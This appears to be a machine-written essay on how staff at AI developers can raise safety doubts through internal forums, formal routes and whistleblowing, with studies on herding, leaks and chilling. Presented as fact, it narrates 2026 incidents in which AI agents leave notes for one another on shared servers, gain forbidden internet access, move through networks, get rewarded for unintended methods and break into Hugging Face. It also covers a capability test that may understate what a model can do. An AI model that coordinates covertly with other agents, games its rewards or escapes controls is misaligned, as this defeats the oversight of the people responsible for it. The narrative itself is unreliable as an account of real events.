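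Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that people's influence on each other can improve a group's answer if nobody has too much of it. They put people into networks of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. In one kind of network, each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own answer twice. The error of the group's average fell in 12 of 13 trials, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations on average. In control groups, whose members saw no other answers, it barely changed.

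The likely reason is that people with worse first answers changed them more. The accurate people mostly kept their answers, and the others moved closer to those answers.

In the other kind of network, one central person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. If the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. If it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. A company forum probably works more like this network when a famous researcher or the chief executive replies first. Leaders who want to learn something from a thread should ask for observations before giving their own opinion.

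Equal influence does not guarantee a better answer. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people and found that the shape of the network matters only in combination with how people's first guesses are distributed.

Influence is also more dangerous when people flag posts because flagging is a yes-or-no choice, so they can't meet in the middle as two people who guess 2 and 10 can. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) showed that when people see each other's votes, the initial majority tends to grow whether or not it is right, because people already in it rarely switch.

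Sharing numbers before the vote doesn't always solve this. They describe a team that must decide whether building software will cost more than $100,000, when the true cost is lower. Discussion brings the team's average estimate down from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but the share who wrongly think it will cost more than $100,000 rises from 60% to 80%. They advise keeping people independent if the group has to decide by voting.

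### How well this evidence fits a company

The participants in these experiments were students, paid volunteers and anonymous users of public websites, and none had a manager who could see how they voted. Leonardi's research took place inside companies but didn't test whether warnings got through. The size of the effects could therefore be quite different at an AI developer.

Some of the closest evidence comes from peer review of machine-learning research. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at ICML, a leading conference. The researchers chose borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for half of the papers and the most negative reviewer to open it for the other half, then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme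 to contribute. They found no evidence that the conference accepted more papers when the positive reviewer went first, as it would have if the opening argument had swayed the other reviewers.

The reviewers had each written a review independently before the discussion, which may have protected them. A company can copy this by asking a few people to write down their view of a warning before they read the thread. But the trial tested only whether it matters who speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised study in which other people's opinions strongly affected experts' evaluations, and a study of medical reviewers in which discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. Two engineers who leave a meeting in agreement may likewise have agreed on the wrong answer.

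### Performative posting, and the danger of the label

Performative posts add to the noise. People write them mainly to be seen holding a view, not to inform or to change a decision. One employee may denounce a release because his friends admire people who do, and another may write "So proud of how seriously we take safety!" an hour after the chief executive's talk.

A performative post usually names no particular test or decision and contains nothing a reader could check. It often appears in the busiest channel rather than the one the responsible team reads. The most useful sign comes later, when the poster ignores a specific question or responds by repeating the original complaint.

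But a frightened or exhausted person can write the same way. The Google employee who called Bard "worse than useless" gave no example either, though Bard's errors were real.

Anger is an especially poor reason to ignore a post. Suppose 4 of the month's 10 serious posts are angry, along with 200 of the other 990. A team that ignores angry posts will save about a fifth of its reading but miss 40% of the serious warnings. In practice, serious warnings may well be angry more often than other posts, because someone who has politely reported the same fault twice and heard nothing is unlikely to be polite the third time.

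A manager who wants to release on time can also too easily dismiss a post as performative. He can do so without checking the logs, and nobody can prove him wrong about the poster's motives.

Replying to what a post says is safer than questioning why someone wrote it. If someone writes "This test is a joke and everyone knows it", a colleague can ask, "Which runs made you think so?" If the poster lists three, the team can check them, and whether she wanted applause no longer matters. If she doesn't answer, someone should ask once more in private, because she may have evidence that she can't post. After that, the team can move on without having accused her of anything.

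### Answering objections instead of counting them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer organisation that develops technical standards for the internet, does much of its work on open mailing lists. Anyone can join, so it has had to find ways to deal with crowds of people posting the same opinion. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) argues that a group should address objections rather than count them. This means considering each objection properly and giving a reason for the outcome, though the group can still go ahead over the objector's protests.

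Resnick gives the example of a protocol that 100 people support. A few others object that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down, and nobody answers them. The group does not have consensus, however many people write that the document is ready.

In his opposite example, a handful of experts have discussed and rejected one member's preferred algorithm. The member recruits 100 people, many from his own company, to post in its favour. The chair explains the group's reasons to each of them and asks, "Do you have further information that indicates something different?" None of them replies, so the chair can go ahead despite the 100 objections, without having to decide whether they were sincere.

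The same rule would work for the engineer's three runs. If 100 colleagues write that the model is ready, they still haven't explained why the logs are incomplete. If a second machine produces complete logs and 100 people still demand a delay, the head of testing can ask them what the new result leaves unexplained.

Resnick also suggests asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of "Is everyone OK with choice A?", which invites every minor complaint. The first question is more likely to bring out the serious ones. He warns that a poll can silence a small minority, as it might have silenced the engineer who was one of only five doubters.

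The rule depends on the judgement of whoever decides that an objection has an adequate answer. IETF participants can appeal that decision, but at a company the person deciding may be the manager who wants the release. Resnick's document is informational and doesn't bind anyone, and he admits that many of the IETF's practices are inconsistent with it.

People can also abuse requests for evidence. *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026), the IETF's new moderation policy, lists "sealioning" as disruptive. Sealioning means making incessant demands for evidence while staying superficially polite. A manager could wear down the engineer this way by asking for another 400 runs each time she answers him. Whoever asks for more evidence should say what result would settle the question.

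### What the remedies cost

Hiding vote counts is the most direct protection against herding. While the counts are hidden, the forum must also stop sorting posts by score, or readers will be able to guess the counts from the order. But votes help people find good posts quickly. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared visible and independent voting on explanations in online courses, and suggests that some herding helped students identify good explanations more efficiently. Hiding the counts also keeps people from seeing how many colleagues share a worry. A reasonable compromise is to hide each post's count for the first two days, then show it.

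Another option is to keep the votes visible but adjust the score. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes giving less weight to votes that follow the majority and more to votes against it. In one example, two answers each have three up-votes and three down-votes. The answer that got its up-votes first receives a slightly lower score, because its later critics had to go against the trend. The adjustment keeps more of the information in the votes, but employees may not trust a score they can't work out themselves.

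A separate channel for technical observations would keep posts about the three runs apart from arguments about company policy. It is easy to set up, but it splits the audience. A colleague who knows about logging may follow only the general channel, and people with a vague but important worry may think the technical one is closed to them. The technical channel's description should include a note that questions are welcome, and someone should copy promising posts into it from the general channel.

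Moderators can move posts, calm arguments and ask for missing details. They also have power over what staff say about their own employer, which staff may resent, as some did at Google. The IETF's moderation policy has several safeguards that a company could copy. It calls for at least five moderators, who work under published procedures and can't sit on the bodies that hear appeals against them. Moderators must immediately tell anyone whose participation they restrict, and must normally announce suspensions longer than 14 days to the forum. The policy gives them no power to delete or redact what people have written. Disagreeing with the consensus doesn't by itself count as disruptive under the policy.

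A company can't copy all of this. For example, it may have to remove a post that contains restricted data. The moderator should then leave a note in its place and pass the original to someone allowed to read it, so that the warning isn't lost. Five people moderating for two hours a week each would also spend about 43 hours a month, three times as long as the testing team needs to check its 28 posts.

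The last remedy is a regular summary of open questions, which saves readers from following every thread. Someone still has to read every post, and at one minute each, 1,000 posts take almost 17 hours. That person also becomes central to the network, and everyone else may adopt their mistakes. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* notes that people at the centre of a network can act as "a troublesome bottleneck" instead of a helpful filter. Several people should take turns writing the summary, and each entry should link to the original post so that its author can correct the wording.

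An entry for the engineer's post might read: "Why do 3 of 400 logs from the file-reading test not show the model opening the data file? The machine was almost idle, so heavy load doesn't explain it. Someone has since wiped the machine. No one has answered this yet." The entry should stay on the list, regardless of up-votes or how long the discussion has been silent, until someone explains the logs or a person with authority over the release states in writing why it can go ahead without an explanation.

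## Leaks, and the silence that comes from being seen

Anyone who reads the engineer's post may know something about the logger, and may also forward the post to a journalist. If each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing it on, and readers act independently, the chance that a post with n readers leaks is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The risk of a leak is about 0.5% for a post with 50 readers and about 39% for one with 5,000. A hundred posts with 50 readers each carry the same combined risk as one post that all 5,000 people read. Ten posts that everyone reads carry a combined risk of more than 99%, so a large company with a busy forum should expect parts of it to appear in the press. Some of Anthropic's internal Slack messages reached The New York Times in June 2026.

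The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and the real chance varies a lot. Few people would leak a question about three incomplete logs, but several might leak a post titled "The model is cheating on our tests". Some people are also far more likely to leak than others. If one of 5,000 employees copies everything he can see, a company-wide post is certain to reach him, while a post to 50 employees chosen at random has a 1% chance of reaching him.

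Outsiders can also get into internal channels without an insider's help. Anadolu Ajansı's *Birkaç aylık şirketin, Anthropic'in iç verilerine 12 saatten kısa sürede sızdığı bildirildi* covers an October 2026 draft report by Cathedral, a young American cybersecurity firm, which said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal messaging app in under 12 hours. The app held conversations about the company's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Restricting a channel to 50 people does little to stop an intruder who can read every channel.

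### What a leak can cost

The most serious harm comes from details that help attackers. If an engineer posts that a monitoring tool doesn't cover a certain kind of test, her colleagues can fix the gap, but a hacker who reads the post can exploit it. At OpenAI, where many staff connect ChatGPT to Slack, an AI system might conceivably see the post too. The danger usually passes once someone fixes the gap.

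Other leaks are embarrassing but would not help anyone break into a computer. In March 2026 CNBC obtained a partial transcript of an OpenAI all-hands meeting in which Sam Altman told staff who might have views on particular military strikes, "You don't get to weigh in on that" (quoted by Techdirt). Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that his team was becoming an "advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Windows Central relays both his message and the internal memo in which an executive rejected the charge.

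Embarrassment does less damage than a security breach, but executives feel it personally and may respond by restricting what staff can say or ask, as Meta did when it began to filter questions for its leaders. Fear of embarrassment can also affect research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

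The third harm is legal. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal chat messages. Requests for legal advice are usually exempt, but a company-wide question about a logger is not. If the model later injured someone, that person's lawyers could use the engineer's post to argue that the company knew its test was doubtful.

A company that deletes messages quickly still has to preserve relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit. In 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to do so in an antitrust case. Google automatically deleted many internal chats after 24 hours, and some employees had deliberately moved sensitive conversations into those chats. A company that works this way also loses its own record of who warned about what.

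An unanswered warning does the most damage in court. If the thread shows that the head of testing reran the test on a second machine and explained the gaps, the company can use the thread as evidence that it took care. Discouraging the post wouldn't remove the fault, and lawyers could still question the engineer under oath about what she had noticed.

### When a leak serves the public

The public knows about the two emails to OpenAI's executives and the internal note about Bard because people inside the companies talked to reporters. The risk fell partly on customers and firms such as Hugging Face, which had no say in it and could not learn of it through the company's internal channels. A leak can give them a chance to protect themselves and give regulators a reason to ask questions.

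But a leaker may know only part of the story. He may pass on an angry post without the reply that settled it, or without realising that it reveals an unfixed weakness. If the company reacts by closing the channel, the leak can also make it harder for the next person to raise a doubt. The case for leaking is therefore strongest when someone has tried the internal routes and the danger falls mainly on outsiders. Even then, a confidential report to a regulator may do as much good with less exposure.

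Employees can also go public under their own names. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his resignation letter on X. It drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Employees who do this can choose what to disclose and can answer questions, but they give up their jobs and their access to the tests that worried them, so they can't do it every time they have a doubt.

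### One post for several audiences

Chilling means people hold back what they would otherwise say because of who may see it or what may follow. In a company-wide forum, the engineer has to think about colleagues, managers and possible outsiders at once, a mixing of audiences that social media researchers call context collapse. A colleague in infrastructure wants every detail and won't mind a half-formed theory, but the head of testing may read the same theory as an accusation. If the post leaks, a journalist may quote it without mentioning the other 397 runs.

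She could write something that would offend nobody, such as "We observed minor logging irregularities in a small number of runs." That would be safe in a newspaper or a courtroom but useless, because a colleague who knew exactly when the logger drops lines would have no reason to connect that with her test.

Fear of being seen is likely to suppress weak doubts first. An engineer who has found the answer key on the test machine may speak up despite the risk, while one with three odd logs may decide they aren't worth an argument with her boss. The loss is greater than it seems, because a company can't combine weak signs that nobody reports.

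In the earlier example of four teams, one team's observation implied a 6% chance of a faulty test, two together implied 16%, and the company ought to delay the release if the chance was above 10%, so it needs to hear from at least two teams. If each team independently has a 50% chance of keeping quiet, there is a 31% chance that fewer than two will speak and the company will go ahead with the release. If each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet, that rises to 82%. Readers may also take the other teams' silence as a sign that they looked and found nothing, which would make matters worse.

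### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Researchers seldom have a record of what people say when they don't expect an audience. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is an exception. Its staff recorded meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 Alan Greenspan, the chairman, revealed to Congress that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts going back to the 1970s. The committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore read what members said before and after they knew outsiders would see their words.

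In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) examined whether members of the Federal Open Market Committee disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals. They studied the discussion as well as the formal votes because the committee already published the votes, and only the discussion had been private. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement. Publicity may not be the whole explanation, since Greenspan's reputation grew during the 1990s and this may have made members defer to him more.

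Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing new members with experienced ones. A new member has more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect her more. Changes in the economy or in the chairman's standing should affect everyone more evenly. They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics and measure how each member's contributions changed.

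Publicity seems to have made the newer members better prepared. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they cited more data and covered more topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. But they also became more conformist, taking less part when the committee debated what to do about interest rates and keeping closer to Greenspan's topics.

Hansen and his colleagues also estimated how much each member's contributions influenced what others later discussed. The newer members' influence rose after 1993, which suggests that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

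Greenspan was in the room before and after the change. The change added an audience of outsiders who would read the transcript five years later, and even that altered the discussion. An engineer whose post might be in a newspaper next week has more to worry about. She can also stay silent, while committee members took turns to speak and had to say something. The studies could detect blander contributions, but in a company forum the main effect could be that people don't post.

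The good effect, greater care, probably carries over too. An engineer about to write to 5,000 people is more likely to recount the runs and check which machine they used. A wide audience could therefore lead to fewer posts about technical risk, but with better evidence. A company-wide forum is a worse place to ask a junior employee whether the head of testing is wrong to go ahead.

### Curtains in a phone factory

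Being watched by managers can also make people hide things that work well. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see the whole production floor. He placed Chinese-speaking students among the workers as undercover researchers. The students found that workers had devised quicker ways to do their jobs but went back to the official methods whenever a manager approached, because they thought it was easier to hide an improvement than to explain it.

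Bernstein then put curtains around a few randomly chosen production lines. Over the following months, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15% compared with the others. The curtains gave each group privacy from outsiders, but workers inside could still see one another, so they could try out changes and pass on the ones that worked.

Only a few lines had curtains, and Bernstein measured phone production, not fault reporting. The workers also had a reason to be wary, since they were departing from the rules. But an engineer with an untested theory is in a similar position. If she can first discuss it with a few colleagues who won't judge her for being wrong, she may find the obvious mistake or realise that the theory is worth pursuing. If she can only discuss it in front of the head of testing, she may keep to the official view until she is certain.

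Privacy can also let a team start skipping a tedious check without anyone outside noticing. In Bernstein's experiment, the curtain hid how people worked, but managers could still count and inspect the finished phones. A company could likewise keep a team's informal discussions private and still require it to publish its test results, including the odd ones.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be for colleagues to tell what is safe to say. When the news came out on 1 October, OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. A week later, the three replied with their letter about colleagues being "afraid to speak".

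Their accounts differ. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or when, and put nothing in writing (NPR). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini).

Mikita Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to Korbak and colleagues, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

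Jasmine Wang's case was about an executive's email inbox, which she had access to for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny giving The Information the material for an article about OpenAI's Astra model, and say they had no chance to answer a rumour about a shared board-level memo.

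OpenAI disputes their version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Welborn's *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described, in a public statement, a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter".

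OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they allegedly broke. It is also not known whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell which side is right. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI may have found real violations that it would have overlooked in employees who caused less trouble.

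The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. The three say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as it went along. If they are right, someone who followed the norms of August could have broken those of October. If OpenAI is right, its staff could avoid the same outcome by reading the policy. Colleagues who know only what the press has reported can't tell which lesson to draw.

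The reasons they say OpenAI gave for dismissing them do not include a post in an internal forum. But the dismissals could still discourage people from posting. A colleague might think OpenAI's account is probably true but see a 25% chance that it was punishing critics. If it was, she estimates a 5% chance that a critical post would lose her her job. Her overall risk is then about 1.25%. She might accept that risk to report finding the answer key on the test machine, but not to report three odd logs that are probably harmless.

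A general denial won't reassure her much, because a company that did punish critics would deny it too. OpenAI may have good reasons to say little in public. The details might be sensitive, and employers are often wary of discussing former staff while a lawsuit is possible. Those reasons are weaker for not telling the three themselves. A private letter naming the rule, the date and the document would have given each of them something specific to accept or contest.

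OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what the two researchers had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said a memo he had sent to the board about weak security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

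By the end of October 2026, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had responded to the latest case by asking Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). It is still unknown whether staff raise fewer concerns than they did in September, because nobody has published a count of posts or reports before and after. The letter is evidence that three people with many friends at the company believed staff would raise fewer.

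### How small should the audience be?

The simplest remedy for leaks is to let fewer people read each post, but this also reduces the chance of reaching the person with the missing fact. The table compares the chance of a leak with the chance of reaching that person, using the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak per reader and assuming readers are a random sample of the company.

| Readers | Chance of a leak | Chance that a reader has the fact, if 1 employee in 100 does | The same, if 1 employee in 1,000 does |
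|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 5% | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 39% | nearly 100% | 99% |

If 1 employee in 100 knows about the logger, a post to 500 people is almost certain to reach one of them, and including the other 4,500 adds a lot of risk for very little benefit. If only 1 in 1,000 knows, the wider audience may be worth it. The engineer can also choose a more relevant audience, since 50 people who work on infrastructure are more likely to know about logging software than 500 people from all over the company.

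She can do this only if she knows where to look. For an unfamiliar danger, such as agents leaving notes for each other, nobody can say in advance which team has seen something similar. Having many small channels can also make a company's forum look open while the important conversations happen elsewhere. One way to limit this is to let everyone see a list of the restricted channels, with each one's subject and the name of someone who can grant access.

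Restricting the details often works better than restricting the audience. A company can tell thousands of employees that a test may have a fault, and share the log that shows how to exploit it with only the few who need it.

### Anonymous posts

Anonymity does not prevent leaks, but it can protect the speaker if one happens. It also helps a junior employee who would rather not contradict her boss in front of everyone. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for certain reports, but not an anonymous forum.

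Anonymity protects people less than it seems to. If only four people had access to the 400 runs, anyone who posts about them must be one of those four, and her writing style may identify her. The company's own administrators may also be able to look up her name. A forum that promises anonymity should state who can identify an author and under what conditions, because people who find out later will stop trusting such promises.

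Anonymity also makes it hard for readers to judge whether an author knows the system, or whether four posts are independent observations from four teams or the work of one persistent person. A trusted person outside the management chain could check the authors' identities and tell readers whether the posts come from separate teams. It also helps if authors can return to the thread under the same pseudonym to answer questions, which are usually the most useful replies to an odd result.

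### Rules that people can follow

Vague rules about sensitive information can silence more people than strict ones. If nobody knows where the limit is, cautious people will stay well away from it and bold people will take risks they don't understand. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and an unnamed research leader there wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations, according to NPR. A rule for internal posts could be as short as this:

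> In any technical channel, you may post test names, run numbers, counts and your own interpretation. Do not post passwords, restricted logs or steps that would let someone repeat an attack. If you aren't sure, ask the information desk, which will reply within one working day. We will not discipline you for following its answer, even if the answer is wrong.

The last sentence matters most in a crisis. No policy written in advance could have covered every question that came up in the Hugging Face investigation, so people needed someone who could quickly give a ruling they could rely on. A similar desk could approve contacts with outside experts and record what an employee may share and with whom. If the company later tightened the rules, it would announce the date of the change, and nobody would be held responsible for what it had allowed in August.

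The rules should also separate secrets from criticism. If an employee posts "I think this test is too weak to justify a release," a leak may embarrass the company but would give an attacker almost nothing. If the company classes such posts as sensitive, employees can break the rules just by disagreeing.

### Protecting people who were wrong

A ban on retaliation, such as the one in OpenAI's policy, is hard to enforce because an employer can usually find another reason for a dismissal. If 30% of staff have broken some rule about information in the past year, a manager who wants to fire a critic will have a real violation to cite about 30% of the time. Proving that the violation occurred doesn't show that it was the reason for the dismissal.

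The useful comparison is with how the company treated employees who broke the same rule but had criticised nobody. Outsiders can't make this comparison, but a board committee could, without publishing anyone's personal details. The committee could review every proposed dismissal of someone who had raised a technical concern in the previous year, and require management to give the employee its reasons in writing. This would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could protect its secrets in the meantime by suspending a suspected leaker's access without prejudging the case.

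The protection should also cover honest mistakes, since most weak doubts turn out to be unfounded. If the engineer's three logs reflect a harmless glitch and she is left out of the next project, everyone who followed the thread will notice. The head of testing can reply under her post, in his own name, that the glitch is now fixed and that she was right to ask.

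## Choosing a channel for a particular doubt

The engineer can safely post a description of her three odd logs, because it would help no attacker and accuse nobody. Other doubts need more care. An employee can usually choose a channel by asking seven questions in order and letting the first "yes" decide where to go first:

1. Is harm under way, or is a safeguard failing now?
2. Would the details help an attacker?
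3. Does the doubt implicate someone who would normally handle it?
4. Has someone broken a written commitment, or is someone about to?
5. Is the meaning unclear, so that other teams may hold missing pieces?
6. Is the doubt about a shared standard or the company's direction?
7. Is it a disagreement with a decision that someone has already made?

The questions that might rule out a forum post come before those that favour one, because a mistaken post is hard to undo, while someone who files a report today can still post tomorrow. If AI agents are attacking a server, an employee who spends an hour writing a careful post can't get that hour back. Once 5,000 colleagues have read a working method of attack, the employee can't take it back. A manager who hears early about a report against him may have time to hide the evidence.

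A broken commitment comes fourth because an employee's legal protection can depend on whom she tells. If she has reasonable cause to believe that a large developer has broken its published safety framework, California law protects her when she tells a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, according to LawAI. A company-wide post isn't clearly covered, even if one of those people reads it.

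People often disagree because one of them lacks a fact, so an employee who thinks the head of testing is wrong to go ahead should first find out what he knows. If they agree on the facts and she still objects, further replies will mostly repeat the same arguments, and she needs to file a formal dissent. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff in this position to consider whether the decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated. If so, it advises, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair, but a well-meant decision can still be dangerous.

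A forum suits doubts about a shared standard because they concern everyone who works under that standard. Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* gives an example, though it concerns the company's purpose more than technical risk. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement but later said that the principles had not changed. An employee pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, and many colleagues said they were disappointed. The employee learned that others shared the objection, but the company kept the new principles.

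If more than one answer is "yes", the later ones help in choosing a second channel. If every answer is "no", talking to a colleague or manager will probably be enough.

| Kind of doubt | First channel | Second channel | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under way, or a safeguard failing | Whoever has stop authority | Formal route, then a post once the danger is contained | Delay does more damage than an unnecessary pause |
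| Details would help an attacker | Formal route, with restricted access | A post without the details | Nobody can take back a leaked method |
| Implicates someone who would handle it | Formal route, to someone outside that person's chain of command | A board member or outside authority | The person could bury or soften the report |
| Broken written commitment | Formal route | Outside authority | Someone must decide, and the law may protect the reporter |
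| Unclear meaning | Open forum | Formal route, if nobody explains it by a set date | A stranger may have the missing fact |
| Shared standard or company direction | Open forum | Formal request for a written answer | Everyone affected needs to hear the reasons |
| Disagreement with a decision already made | Formal dissent | Appeal | Someone has to re-examine the decision |

### What companies tell their staff

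The closest published match to this table is in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, which lists three channels for safety concerns. Staff can use an emergency alert system for incidents, a "general concern sharing forum" to suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel to report possible violations of the company's scaling policy.

These channels cover urgent harm, general doubts and broken commitments, but leave gaps. Anthropic describes the emergency system as being for "potential harmful uses of our services", which fits a customer misusing a model better than an agent escaping from an internal test. Anthropic doesn't say who can read the concern-sharing forum, so the forum may not be open to the whole company. No channel is obviously meant for an employee who thinks the company followed its rules but made a bad decision.

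OpenAI's advice to start with ordinary discussion suits unclear doubts, but it helps less when the person someone would usually talk to is the problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, but Google's Code of Conduct describes channels for raising concerns and bans retaliation against employees and the extended workforce.

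### An unexplained pattern in a training log

Suppose a researcher checking a training run finds 12 unfamiliar files on a shared software server. Each contains a short request for help that an AI agent seems to have written, although the agents are supposed to work alone.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes a very similar case at OpenAI. On 12 May 2026, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on a shared server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day.

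The researcher first checks whether the agents have reached the internet or changed anything outside their own runs. Suppose they haven't. She leaves the shared server password out of anything she writes because it would help an attacker, but describing the notes is fairly harmless. The notes don't implicate a colleague, and she knows of no broken commitments. She posts in the open forum because she doesn't know what the notes mean and other teams' agents may be writing them too.

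Her post should give the number of notes from each week of the run, because twelve notes spread evenly over two months would be less worrying than one in the first month and eleven in the second. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in.

She should also set a short deadline, because training can strengthen a bad habit while people are still discussing it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found some agents had received rewards after using unintended methods, which can reinforce the behaviour. If nobody has explained the notes within two days, she files a report.

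The right channel changes if a colleague replies that agents in his run have internet access they shouldn't have. A safeguard is failing, so she should immediately contact someone who can stop the run. One of OpenAI's teams was already in this position when it noticed the message board in late May, because it had also seen forbidden internet access. By the order of these questions, the team should have asked for a stop before posting.

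*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the company's account, similarly says that agents messaging each other or going online "is not the kind of thing you can shrug off". This is easier to say in hindsight, but nobody had to guess what the agents were planning in order to see that they had got past a control.

Asking for a stop might not have worked either. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the run continue even though they knew agents were also using the server to move through the network. This is a good reason to have a second channel in mind.

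### A test that may understate what a model can do

Suppose a company gives a new model 200 tasks to test whether it can break into software, and has promised much stronger security for any model that solves at least half. The model solves 76, or 38%. A tester notices that 48 of the failures happened when one of the model's tools crashed. She gives it a different tool for 8 of those tasks, and it solves 5. If it did equally well on all 48, it would solve 30 of them, and its score would rise to 53%.

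Eight tasks are a small sample. If she had no idea beforehand how often the new tool would help, five successes would mean roughly a 75% chance that the true score is at least 50%. Someone should rerun the other 40 tasks, but that takes computing time she can't book herself.

The company hasn't released the model, so no harm is under way. But a post that named the better tool could show a hacker how to get more out of the model, so she files the full result through the formal route. The person who built the test would normally review the result and may be embarrassed by the mistake, so she asks for a reviewer who didn't help build it.

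She can still ask a narrower question in the open forum: "Have tool crashes cut short any of your long tests this month? I'm collecting counts." Other testers can check their own results without learning how to make the model more dangerous.

If a company scores a model's risk too low, it can break a safety promise without anyone deciding to. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes such a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. One sign of the framework's "Critical" level is that a model can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this protects people only if someone recognises that a model has reached it.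 After the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts argued that OpenAI's models might already have done so.

The forum is sometimes the better first choice for a doubt about a capability test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's judgement that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Models had come to score so high on most of the relevant tests that the results no longer settled the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

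Sixteen people can easily miss something rare. If 5% of employees have watched the model do a junior researcher's job unaided, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). Asking the whole company would probably turn up some examples. An account of a model doing ordinary research also gives an attacker much less help than a method for breaking into software.

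### An instruction to skip a required evaluation

On Monday a manager tells an engineer to skip the biological-weapons test on a model due for release on Thursday, because the previous version passed. The company's published safety framework requires the test for every new model.

She should first check whether the requirement applies. The framework might exempt minor updates, or someone with the authority might have approved an exception. She can ask her manager in writing, "Who approved a release without this test, and where can I read the approval?" This gives him a chance to correct an honest mistake. If she has reason to think he would hide evidence, she should go straight to the formal route.

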